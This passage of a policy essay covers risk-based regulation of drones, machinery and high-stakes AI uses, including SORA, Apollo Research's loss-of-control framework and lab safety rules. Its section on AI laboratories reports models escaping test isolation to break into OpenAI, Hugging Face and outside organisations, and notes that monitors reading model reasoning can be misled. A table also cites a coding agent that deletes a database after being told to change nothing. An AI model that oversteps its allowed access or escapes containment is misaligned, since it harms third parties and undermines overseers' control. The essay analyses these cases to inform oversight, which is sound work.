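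The greater danger for workers is a late or incomplete transfer. If machinery had stayed in the main regime, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically in August 2028. Now they depend on further rules from the Commission, which missed its deadline for the high-risk guidelines. Lawmakers could have removed most of this risk by keeping the AI Act's requirements in force for machinery until the replacements applied.

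## Drones

Aviation regulators rank a drone flight more by where it goes than by the machine. A small drone is almost harmless over an empty field, but in January 2025 a hobbyist's drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and grounded it for days. European rules for civil drones therefore define three categories of operation. (Armed drones come under military rules.)

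The open category is for low-risk flights that need no permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground, and avoid crowds. The specific category covers riskier flights, such as deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, and the operator usually needs authorisation from the national aviation authority. The certified category is closest to ordinary aviation and includes any drone that carries passengers.

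### How SORA works

If a flight in the specific category fits no standard scenario, the operator usually has to assess it with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a worldwide group of aviation regulators, published the current version, 2.5, in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and kept version 2.0 in force.

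SORA is designed to make drones no more dangerous to people not involved in the flight than crewed aircraft are. Its target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per ten million flight hours in airspace where pilots mostly handle separation themselves, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers handle it.

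Operators look up a ground risk class from the drone's size, top speed and the number of people below, so they don't have to calculate these rates. A tenfold rise in population density usually adds one class, and a safeguard that cuts the risk about tenfold removes one. Air risk runs from class a, where a drone will hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, to class d, where it often could.

Each of the two classes corresponds to an assurance level from I to VI, which is how confident the authority must be that the flight will stay under control. The flight gets the higher of the two levels.

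| Assurance level | Final ground class that calls for it | Air class that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 or 2 | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | None |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | None |
| VI | 7 | d |

Flights above ground risk class 7 belong in the certified category. The higher of the ground and air risk levels applies, so a mild risk in one can't offset a severe risk in the other, as it can in a questionnaire that adds up points.

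### The same drone over farmland and over a town

This example uses an invented delivery drone that is 1.8 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres a second and flies beyond its pilot's sight. The ground classes below follow EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The air classes are assumed, on the basis that more helicopters fly over the town.

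| | Farmland | Town |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 30 | 3,000 |
| Initial ground class | 4 | 6 |
| Credit for people being indoors | None | −1 |
| Final ground class | 4 | 5 |
| Air class | b | c |
| Assurance level | III | IV |
| Who vouches for the design | The designer, if the authority agrees | EASA, in a design verification report |

The operator can claim the credit in the town if most people there are under roofs the drone wouldn't break through. Without the credit, the flight would be at level V, and the drone would need a type certificate, the kind of approval that airliners have. The operator therefore has a strong reason to argue that people are indoors, even if the route crosses a street market.

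The assurance level determines how well the operator must support each of 17 safety objectives. At low robustness the operator declares that it meets the objective, at medium it supplies evidence such as test results, and at high an independent body checks. Ten of the objectives become stricter over the town:

| Objective | Farmland (III) | Town (IV) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | Medium | High |
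| A competent company designed and built the drone | Low | Medium |
| Essential parts meet an airworthiness standard | Not required | Medium |
| The design takes account of system safety | Low | Medium |
| The radio link suits the flight | Low | Medium |
| Outside services, such as satellite navigation, are good enough | Medium | High |
| The drone automatically stays within its flight limits if the crew makes a mistake | Low | Medium |
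| The flight can recover safely from human error | Low | Medium |
| The controls and displays suit the people who use them | Low | Medium |
| The drone is built for bad weather and other harsh conditions | Medium | High |

The operator must also consider what happens if the drone leaves its planned area. The operator checks the population out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, here 5.4 kilometres, and looks for large outdoor crowds within a kilometre. A football stadium near the farmland could therefore lead to stricter requirements for keeping the drone inside its planned area.

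A parachute worth one point would lower the farmland flight to level II, but the town flight would stay at IV because of the air traffic. Oddly, the operator would not get a lower assurance level for fitting the parachute where more people could be hit.

A single farmhouse could also change the farmland result, because the most densely populated part of the route sets the ground class. For flights at this height, EASA suggests population maps with 200-metre squares. A farmhouse with four residents would give its square a density of 100 people per square kilometre, which raises the ground class to 5 and the assurance level to IV. The consultancy Egis complains in *SORA 2.5 and the Population Density Problem* that the new method can still inflate the level and make approvals difficult.

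The complaint is fair if the drone spends two seconds of a long flight over the house, because the target is set in deaths per flight hour. But an average over the whole route would understate the risk to a family that the drone passes 50 times a day. The operator could route the drone around the house, which seems better than changing the method.

### What AI adds, and how it fails

A pilot who can see the drone can also watch for other aircraft, and JARUS accepts this as a safeguard against collisions in any air class. When the drone is beyond the pilot's sight, it needs another safeguard. Over the farmland, a receiver that picks up other aircraft's position signals and a rule to descend quickly might be enough. But some light aircraft don't broadcast these signals, so developers train vision models to find them in camera images.

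Such a model has little time. If the drone and a light plane flying at 60 metres a second meet head-on, the gap shrinks by 90 metres every second. JARUS assumes that a human observer can't detect traffic beyond about 3.7 kilometres, which would leave 41 seconds. A model that first recognises the plane at 900 metres would have ten seconds. At long range the plane is a small mark in the image, and a model trained mostly on images of aircraft against clear sky may miss one in front of a hillside.

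AI can also choose a landing site when a drone's motor fails or its battery runs low. It might mistake a weed-covered pond for a lawn. It might also correctly identify a playground as empty a minute before children come out, and better image recognition wouldn't prevent that. Switching everything off, the simplest fallback for a factory robot, would make a flying drone fall.

### What regulators require of learned components

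JARUS intends SORA to cover every degree of automation, but none of its 17 objectives is specific to machine learning. At levels I to III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement about a vision model, as it may for a motor.

Operators can support some objectives with test flights, and EASA gives a figure of 3,000 hours for level III. If the drone never goes out of control in that time, the rule of three puts the true rate below about one loss of control per 1,000 hours. At that upper limit, the drone would meet the target of one death per million hours only if fewer than one in 1,000 losses of control killed someone.

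The same hours are much weaker evidence about collision avoidance. If the drone meets an aircraft on a collision course once in 1,000 hours, the tests will include about three such encounters. Avoiding all three would still leave a failure rate of up to 63 percent possible, because

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05.

Developers therefore need simulated encounters too, like those that Lee and colleagues used to find faults in ACAS X.

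EASA has a separate programme for AI. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes systems that assist a person, work in a team with a person, or decide and act largely alone. For the first two groups, developers must define the operating domain and show that their training and test data cover it. They must also show that the model works on data it has not seen, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. EASA calls this "learning assurance", which replaces the complete written requirement that nobody can produce for a learned detector. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

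This approach to distribution shift is sensible but only partly fits drones. A drone that picks its own landing site while its supervisor is busy with 20 other drones would probably count as a system that acts alone, a category the 2024 guidance left for later. The EU's AI Act doesn't directly fill this gap, because it mostly leaves drones to aviation law.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. A fixed model is easier to approve because regulators examine the same version that flies.

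### Crashes and safe miles

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Oregon. Citing federal investigation records, Bloomberg reported that faulty readings from laser sensors had caused the software to register the drones as landed and cut power to their propellers in mid-air. A software update had made the sensors more prone to these errors. Amazon had also removed a physical switch that detected landings on earlier models, though it rejected the suggestion that the switch would have prevented the crashes.

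In October 2025, two MK30s flew into the same crane in Arizona, one shortly after the other. In both pairs of crashes, the second drone repeated the first one's accident before anyone stopped it, though neither pair proves that a learned model failed.

The best long record belongs to Zipline, a company that began by delivering blood in Rwanda. It reports more than 100 million miles of autonomous flight without a serious injury. At an average of 60 miles an hour, that would be about 1.7 million hours, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of

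3/1,700,000 ≈ 1.8 deaths per million hours.

So even this record isn't quite long enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the drones meet SORA's ground target. Much of the flying was also over countryside, so it is weaker evidence for towns.

### American rules for flights beyond sight

A rule called Part 107 has governed small commercial drones in the United States since 2016. Most can't fly beyond the pilot's sight without an individual waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this a significant limitation in disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

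In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The FAA missed a presidential deadline of February 1, 2026 for the final rule. On December 3, four days before a deadline set in law, the text was still under federal review, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Meanwhile, the FAA is extending its trials and adding up to eight participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026).

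DroneXL (2026) reports that the most contested question is which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft near airports, in the busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

This would make the drone's task easier, because it could rely more on radio signals and less on a vision model. But it would put the duty on a pilot who may not see something so small in time. Requiring every low-flying aircraft to carry a beacon would be safer than relying on the pilot's eyes, though owners of older planes would have to pay for it. Ryan also notes that Congress's auditors found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

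### Whole fleets, updates and busy supervisors

SORA's ground target is a rate of deaths per flight hour, so it doesn't limit total deaths. A fleet of 10,000 drones that each fly 2,000 hours a year would log 20 million hours and could kill almost 20 people a year while meeting the target.

The method also says little about drones that fail together. JARUS recommends looking for shared causes of failure when drones fly in relation to one another, as in a light show, but a delivery fleet spread across a city may not fit that description. Suppose a bad update brings down 500 drones in one afternoon and each crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. The chance of at least one death is

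1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 percent.

The simultaneous failure of a city's drones would be serious, but most cities could cope with it, unlike the loss of every hospital's equipment. The test evidence is a greater concern, because 30 identical drones can log 3,000 hours between them in a dry month without exposing a sensor that fails in rain.

Updates cause a similar problem, since the logged hours were flown on the old software. One of the 17 objectives requires a check that the drone matches its approved configuration. This would catch the wrong software version, but not a fault in the approved version. An operator could reduce the risk by updating a few drones first and flying them in varied weather before updating the rest.

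SORA's objectives for the crew cover training, fatigue and the design of the controls, which all matter when one person supervises many drones. But average workload can be misleading. If each of 20 drones needs three minutes of help once every ten hours, the supervisor averages two requests and six minutes of work an hour. If satellite navigation fails across the area, all 20 may need help at once, which would take an hour. With 15 minutes of battery left, the supervisor could help only five of them. An authority should therefore ask how the other 15 would land without help before it accepts the ratio of drones to supervisors.

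Those 15 drones could also hit each other. JARUS leaves collisions between drones to a later edition and expects large operators to keep their own drones apart. That works within one company's fleet, but drones from two companies could descend towards the same park after each drone's software has correctly identified the park as empty.

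## Contexts where one failure could be catastrophic

For a few contexts, safety researchers go further than severity-first ranking and rank by the worst plausible outcome alone. These contexts are usually power and water systems, weapons, and the development of AI itself. Researchers rank them this way because nobody can build up a record of national blackouts or accidental wars large enough to estimate how often they happen. Drone regulators, by contrast, can set a target in deaths per million flight hours because drones crash often enough to estimate a rate, and one crash seldom kills more than a few people.

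### Apollo Research's framework

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clarify what people mean by "loss of control", broadly a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the damage.

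The framework describes each scenario by its severity and its persistence. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the process it has already started.

Suppose an AI system controls how much chlorine a waterworks adds, and a faulty sensor makes it add too little. Staff can switch the system off in a minute, but the undertreated water already in the pipes will still reach people's homes. If it takes 12 hours to get there and a laboratory test for bacteria takes 24, some people will have been drinking it for 12 hours before the result comes back.

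Stix and colleagues use money as a stand-in for both measures and convert it to a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion).

An event that costs $1.4 billion scores 62, and human extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100. They then divide the scale into three degrees.

| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios (of 12) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Costs less than about $1.4 billion and is easy to contain | 0 | A coding agent deletes a company's database after being told to change nothing |
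| Bounded loss of control | Does great damage, but people can contain it at a high cost | 8 | An AI system locks administrators out of essential services, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Is permanent and affects all of humanity | 4 | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. An AI failure that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore be classed as a deviation, although the assessment would have counted a cyberattack that did the same damage as a national-level event.

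The second axis, persistence, also adds nothing to the results, because Stix and colleagues could not estimate it separately and used the same dollar figure for it as for severity. Distinguishing the two is still useful for choosing safeguards. An operator can reduce severity by limiting how many homes one controller serves, and reduce persistence by keeping valves that staff can close by hand.

Under the framework, a context is high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects, and if complexity and a lack of time make the failure likely to spread. Complexity and lack of time are close to the two properties in Perrow's theory. A malfunction need not be more likely in these contexts than elsewhere, and the framework doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. For every context, high-stakes or not, Stix and colleagues recommend examining three things that people can control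 without knowing exactly what the AI system can do.

| What to examine | Meaning | Example at a power company |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The intended use and the place where it happens | Forecasting demand, or switching power lines on and off |
| Affordances | What the system can reach and act on | A connection to the switching equipment |
| Permissions | What the system has authority to do | Reading measurements, but sending no commands |

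The advice is to grant a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. For example, an assistant that forecasts demand needs access to measurements but not to switches. Stix and colleagues expect this to work less well over time, because restrictions also make a system less useful and future systems may be able to persuade poorly informed users to grant more permissions.

They go on to argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough ability and access to cause a disaster once something goes wrong, and that most paths from there eventually lead to one. That conclusion depends on the risk staying up. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent every year, it would reach

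1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

over a century. If better safeguards halved the yearly risk every ten years, the total would never exceed about 18 percent, however long people waited. Stix and colleagues offer no probabilities, so their argument can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

### Power and water

In a power grid, one failure can spread. Suppose three lines supply a city, each can carry 100 megawatts, and each is carrying 80. If one line fails, the other two have to carry 120 each. Both overload and shut down, and the city loses power. If each line had been carrying 60 megawatts, the other two would have carried 90 each and the city would have kept its power.

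Software trained to cut the cost of running a power grid might load the lines to 80 percent of capacity, leaving too little spare capacity if one fails. In a year without a line failure, it would look better than the engineers it replaced, and the test results wouldn't reveal the missing margin. Grid operators usually plan for the loss of any single component, so they could build that rule into conventional equipment that the software can't override.

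Two of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues found concern infrastructure. One involves large power cuts, and the other involves failures that spread between sectors until hospitals and ports slow drastically. Governments don't fully agree on which sectors are critical. The EU's list of highly critical sectors includes banking, waste water and space, while the American list names dams, nuclear reactors and the defence industry.

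Stix and colleagues judge the use and the place together, so that not every use of AI in a broad category comes first. A power company, for example, also uses AI to schedule meter readings. In their military example, a tool that transcribes old documents is not high-stakes, but one that helps to select targets is.

### Targeting tools and armed drones

A targeting tool can work as designed and still select a clinic or a school, because its military database may not show that a building's use has changed since someone last checked. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 200 entries is out of date. A list of 1,000 targets would then contain about five mistakes. If officers compare every target with a new image and catch nine in ten mistakes, they would miss about one mistake for every two such lists. If they look only at the database's old image, they will probably catch none, even though a person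 has approved every strike.

Having to decide quickly makes this worse, because finding a new image or phoning someone who knows the area takes time. The radiologists followed bad advice on mammograms even though they had far longer to look than an officer would. A system's good record adds to the problem, because an officer who has approved 300 correct suggestions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

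If the enemy jams an armed drone's radio link, an operator who notices children near the target can't call the drone off. A drone that continues on its own depends on a vision model that may not have been trained on images of similar streets or people dressed that way. Programming drones to turn back when the link fails would be safer for civilians, but it would let the enemy stop an attack by jamming the signal, so armies have a strong reason not to do it.

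### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. They reportedly killed between 150 and 175 people, including at least 123 children.

Bloomberg later investigated the strike, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that the officials said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. Its headline, however, names only AI. The headline of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to AI from the software company Palantir, although the article's summary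 also lists AI as one factor among several.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI targeting system supplied by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because several teams could have worked at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before.

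Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

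These statements could all be true at once. Software that correctly displays an old record is not faulty in the ordinary sense, and a person can make the final decision while relying too heavily on what the screen shows. It has not been established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude was involved, or what the people who approved the strike saw and checked.

The Pentagon could answer much of this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26. Armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old maps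 long before they had AI, so until the findings are released, Minab is better evidence of the danger in this context than of how much AI adds to it.

### Nuclear weapons

Stix and colleagues say people should reject some uses of AI outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They argue for this only briefly, in a footnote, on the ground that the consequences would be absolute.

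An analyst who ranked by expected harm might disagree. If an AI system had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of starting a war that killed 500 million people, the expected toll would be 50 deaths a year, fewer than ladder falls cause in many countries. The better argument for refusal is that nobody could confirm such a low probability. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million a year would take 30 million years of operation without a failure. Simulations can't supply the missing evidence, because there are no records of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to make them realistic.

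People make mistakes with nuclear weapons too, so Sunstein's objection to strict precaution applies here. If an AI system would halve the risk of an accidental launch, refusing to use it could lead to deaths. But a country could get some of that benefit without handing over control, for example by using the system to flag probable false alarms while only people can order a launch.

A ban on direct control would still allow a warning system to warn a president that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommend a response, although the worst case is the same as under direct control. The president would keep the authority to decide, but would have almost no way to check the advice in time.

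### AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI use their own models to write code and run experiments, often before releasing those models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the fear that systems that help train their successors could speed up progress so much that people can no longer understand or control the result. For this reason, Stix and colleagues include AI research in their list of high-stakes contexts.

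Events in the summer of 2026 provided a more immediate reason. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with safeguards reduced so that the tests would show everything the models could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that, in a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

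A test environment has no customers, but its safety still depends on being isolated from anything important. Without that isolation, the testers were simply giving a hacking task to a very capable model with weakened safeguards. They also faced a dilemma, because testing with all the safeguards on could have made the model look less capable than it was.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training for two weeks. Under the new rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff would have to pause the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A research model later gained limited internet access anyway, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

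Under the stricter rules OpenAI published in November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools and acknowledges that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

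Stopping an agent within 35 seconds of the order is fast, but most of the delay may come before the order. An agent that acts once every five seconds can take seven more actions in 35 seconds, and 720 in the hour that the August rules allowed for an alert and a review. An automatic stop avoids that wait. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI's systems now halt a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This safeguard works only if the monitoring detects the access. Fortune cites research showing that a model's written reasoning, one of the things monitors can read, doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do.

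OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before it continues a major training run. Companies in other dangerous industries make safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities bring new behaviour. By November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

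This should at least make engineers write down why they think a run is safe, so that others can challenge their reasoning. But the company that wants to continue training also judges whether the argument is good enough. An outside reviewer with the power to delay a run would be a stronger check, though a month-long review of each case would be hard to fit into a business where a new model appears every few months.

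### Does EU law cover testing?

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Constantin reports that the office's questions include whether the companies' models run in environments the models can't break out of. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of December 6, the European Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

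It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. It also excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents because both happened during tests.

The other side points out that companies whose models pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice requires them to do so "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

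Pistillo tries to reconcile these rules by reading the AI Act as covering a system once a company puts it to use internally, unless the use is purely scientific. Experiments before that point fall outside the Act. The duties a company has before releasing a covered model are separate. If those duties apply only to models that eventually reach the market, a company that never released its most dangerous model might not breach any of them by testing it carelessly.

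Location could matter too. Under the Act, a company's own use of an AI system counts as putting it into service if the use is in the EU, so a system that staff use only in California might not qualify on that ground. The exclusion for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that these are planned tests with human participants, and an escape would hardly fit that description. California's law is clearer because it explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

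The argument for the exclusion is that researchers need freedom to try things that will mostly never leave the laboratory. That is reasonable for a model that could do little harm if it got out, but if a model can break into other companies' systems, someone has to check the laboratory's containment measures, because they are also a safeguard.

### Ranking by context or by capability

These incidents are relevant to a wider dispute about how to prioritise safeguards. Stix and colleagues would start with the context in which an AI system is used and the access it gives the system, while most leading AI companies strengthen safeguards when a model's capabilities pass a threshold.

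OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows the second approach. The company won't release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Some companies also commit to stopping development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

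The best argument for capability thresholds is that a general-purpose model has no single context, and its developer can't list every use in advance. A threshold also applies before the model is first used, when there are no contexts to rank. The laboratory incidents support this argument. The intended context was an isolated test, but a regulator who looked at the model's hacking ability would have asked how secure the isolation was.

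One reason to prioritise safeguards by context is that a model can harm only what it can reach. Stix and colleagues add that experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, including whether a model would have to be able to copy itself. Companies also measure the same danger differently. For AI research, Anthropic's first threshold was whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was whether AI had substantially accelerated progress. Separate thresholds would also miss cases where two abilities are each below their thresholds but could be dangerous together.

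Considering where a system is used also helps identify dangers that have little to do with its capability. The software that miscalculated home care in Arkansas would have been far below any company's capability threshold. A threshold would not have guarded against an out-of-date entry in a target list either, and a more capable model could increase the danger if officers trusted it more.

The EU's code of practice draws on both approaches but starts from the model. It covers the most advanced general-purpose models and risks that could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale. These risks include attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists the ability to automate AI research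 as one source of such risk. Companies are also asked how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop or oversee other models. Companies that sign agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

The code is voluntary, although the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed and Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The code would do little about a simple program that opens a dam's gates, because that isn't a general-purpose model. The Act's list of high-risk uses might cover the program, but only from December 2027.

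A regulator can use more than one approach, rate the risk under each, and apply the strictest result. Drone authorities already do this with risks on the ground and in the air.

| | Little access to anything important | Access to power, weapons or AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Limited model | Ordinary rules: a spelling checker | Strict rules because of the context: a program that opens dam gates |
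| Very capable model | Strict rules because of the capability: a hacking test in an isolated laboratory | Strict rules on both grounds, or refusal: an agent that runs a power grid |

A capability threshold alone would not cover the dam, and a list of dangerous contexts alone might not cover the hacking test, so safeguards should cover both cases by applying both methods and taking the stricter result. This would require some unnecessary work on capable models that really are well contained. The developer of such a model could qualify for lighter rules by having outsiders try to break the containment, preferably before giving the model the same task.
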